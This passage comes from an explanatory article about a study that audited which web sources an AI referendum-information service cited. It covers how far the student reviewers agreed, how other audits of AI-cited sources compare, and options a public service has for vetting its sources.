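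RÚV also provides the strangest result in the study. The version of the system that the students reviewed never cited it in 287 web answers, but in the April test the model cited it 50 times with the list and 50 times without. By contrast, the reviewed system cited Útvarp Saga, a broadcaster openly opposed to EU membership, in 30 answers, while the model cited it only ten times in each half of the April test.

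The two runs took place a few days apart, with the same questions and search tool and nearly the same prompt. The April test required the model to return its citations as a structured list instead of writing them at the end of its answer. The researchers conclude that the choice of sources depends on the whole configuration, not just the model and the prompt. Part of the difference could also come from how they recorded the citations, because in the April test they traced redirected links to the final page. In either case, an audit of one configuration, including the audit behind the 35% figure, is a poor guide to another. Nobody reviewed the sources from the April test, so they could have been better or worse.

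### How far to trust the reviewers

Only 82 of the 449 answers had more than one reviewer, so most of the flags are one student's opinion. Two reviewers independently flagged a source in only six answers, which is too few to measure how well reviewers agreed about sources. They gave the same verdict on whether an answer was publishable 63% of the time. That is only modest agreement, because they approved about 58% of answers overall, and two reviewers deciding at random at that rate would agree about 51% of the time (0.58² + 0.42²).

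The main figure has also changed. According to TVN24's *Przed referendum na Islandii dominowała dezinformacja*, Hafsteinn Einarsson said on the radio in June that reviewers had challenged at least one source in 43% of cases in a test with 277 questions. That count was presumably provisional, since the review ran until the start of July.

Students who specialize in European affairs may lean towards the EU, and Einarsson and colleagues acknowledge that this could have affected which sources they distrusted. The evidence for such a bias is mixed. Útvarp Saga drew the most flags of any outlet, 12, but one reviewer also flagged an article because the pro-EU European Movement had published it. The business paper Viðskiptablaðið drew no flags, although its readers are as right-leaning as Útvarp Saga's, so the students weren't simply marking down outlets with right-leaning readers. But Viðskiptablaðið's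 readers are also more internationalist than the average Icelander, while Útvarp Saga's are more nationalist. This pattern is consistent with both a bias on the EU question and a real difference in editorial standards.

A better test would have supporters and opponents of membership judge the same sources separately. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI answers about the news, took a related approach, using panels of experts chosen for their different professional and intellectual backgrounds. The panels developed written guidelines and then classified each source as primary, scholarly, think tank, journalistic, commercial or informal. Experts who hadn't helped to write the guidelines reached an agreement of 0.83, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

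This shows that people can apply a source standard consistently if it is specific enough, but the question was also much easier, because two people can agree that a page is journalism and still disagree about whether to believe it. Agreement was lower, at 0.69, on whether a state controls an outlet. The rule for deciding this is also open to dispute, since it marks Al Jazeera as state-controlled but not the BBC.

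In the Icelandic study, Esbvaktin supplied both the material for the questions and the ratings behind the list of trusted sites. It was also the most-cited site, with 84 citations, of which reviewers flagged about 10%, around the average for web sources. A question written from a passage on Esbvaktin will naturally match Esbvaktin's pages, so real users' questions might have led the model there less often. If the site left out part of the debate, the questions would have left it out too.

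### Other audits of cited sources

Studies elsewhere have reached opposite conclusions about whether Google's AI Overviews cite better pages than ordinary search returns. Xu and colleagues tested trending searches and found that the sites cited in the overviews were more credible on average than the first-page results shown with them. On health questions, Agnoli and colleagues found that the cited pages did worse than Google's top five results on four of six credibility criteria. The overviews cited commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline more often, and government and academic sources such as Britain's National Health Service less often.

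Both findings could be right. Google ranks health pages by especially strict standards, so its ordinary health results are harder to improve on. The two groups also used different measures. Xu and colleagues used existing credibility ratings of whole domains and left out domains without a rating. Agnoli and colleagues had software score individual pages, and checked its scores against human coders on the pages for only three questions.

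The choice of categories can also decide the result. *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources* (2026) reports that over 75% of the health sources ChatGPT cited came from established institutions. That category includes news outlets and Wikipedia, but the students in Iceland flagged Wikipedia pages several times. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) uses ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check and counts government sites as credible, so citing the CDC's revised page on vaccines and autism would raise an assistant's score.

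That audit also excludes news sites without a rating. Suppose an assistant cites 100 pages, of which 45 are on sites rated credible, 5 on sites rated poor and 50 on unrated sites. Its credibility rate is 90%, even though half of the pages it cites are on sites nobody has rated. The unrated share could be larger in a small language, where few international raters know the local outlets.

Answers with no citations cause a similar problem. Wilde and colleagues exclude them when scoring source quality, which is reasonable because there is nothing to score. But in the health audit, Agnoli and colleagues found no citations in 17.6% of overviews on high-risk questions, compared with 6.4% on low-risk ones. A product could therefore score well on its sources while giving none for many of its answers to high-risk questions.

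An answer can draw on a good source and still leave out the important part. In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) examined 1,508 real searches about pregnancy and baby care. Health and wellness sites were the most common sources, but only 11% of the AI Overviews contained medical safeguards. Google's older featured snippets, which quote a web page above the search results, contained them in only 7% of cases and linked to commercial sites more often.

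### What a public service could do

Einarsson and colleagues want public services to measure how trustworthy their cited sources are and publish the results. They discuss several other steps, each with a drawback, and don't recommend any single remedy.

The software could enforce an approved list instead of only suggesting it. This would keep out most weak pages, but it would give whoever maintains the list considerable editorial power, which is awkward for a public body. In the April test, enforcing the list would also have removed nearly 80% of the citations, many of them probably sound. The list omits RÚV, which shows how easily a strong source can be left out.

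The service could disclose where each claim comes from and why it chose that source. This would not require banning any sources, but it would leave readers to check them. In an interview reported in Vísir's *Gervigreindin gæti haft áhrif á ESB-atkvæðagreiðsluna*, Hafsteinn Einarsson said that responsibility may ultimately lie with readers, but that not everyone will dig into all the sources. Earlier research cited by Agnoli and colleagues found that people rarely check an AI Overview against its links.

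Experts outside the institution could rate the sources, so that the service wouldn't be judging its own evidence. They would first have to agree on what makes a source trustworthy, and the students' comments show that people use many different standards. One reviewer wanted peer-reviewed articles, while another treated an odd layout as a sure sign of unreliability.

Readers could set the limits themselves by choosing, before they ask, which sites or kinds of source the system may use. Few mainstream products offer this. Letting readers choose avoids giving one editor control, but readers in an echo chamber would probably pick sources they already trust, and the answers would then confirm what they believe.

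Having people review each answer would catch both weak and outdated sources, but it is expensive and too slow for live questions. A private company, Reon, ran its own AI site about the referendum, and Þórisdóttir (2026) reports in *Nei eða já?* that the site had received about 10,000 questions by late May. At the students' rate of €10.45 per answer, reviewing every answer once would have cost about €104,500.

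The researchers therefore propose a second model that checks each cited page against written criteria before the answer appears. This would make every question more expensive, but by far less than a human reviewer would. They suggest testing the model against the students' flags. These are useful examples, but a model that matched them perfectly would also reproduce individual students' unconfirmed judgments.

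Checking sources one at a time also can't detect a one-sided answer, because five respectable sources may all support the same side. The researchers want future reviewers to score the balance of the whole answer as well. This seems particularly important for a service that promises to be even-handed, although reviewers with strong views on the EU may disagree about what counts as balanced.

### After the referendum

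Simsek (2026) reports in *Iceland government respects EU referendum 'No' vote, prime minister says* that voters rejected new talks by 52.8% to 47.2%, on a turnout of 82.5%. Shortly before the vote, the political scientist Eiríkur Bergmann said that fears of Russian interference had not come true. TVN24 reports his view that Icelanders themselves produced most of the false information, mainly about control of the fisheries; a filter for foreign propaganda sites would have missed it.

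The study covers only the period before the launch, so it doesn't show how the service handled real questions or whether it influenced anyone's vote. By the end of the review, the students had edited 103 of the AI's answers and marked them ready for publication, but the final decision rests with the editors. Published answers will need updating, but the prime minister has said that EU membership won't return to the agenda under the current government, and the last time the subject was dropped, nobody updated the archive for more than a decade.
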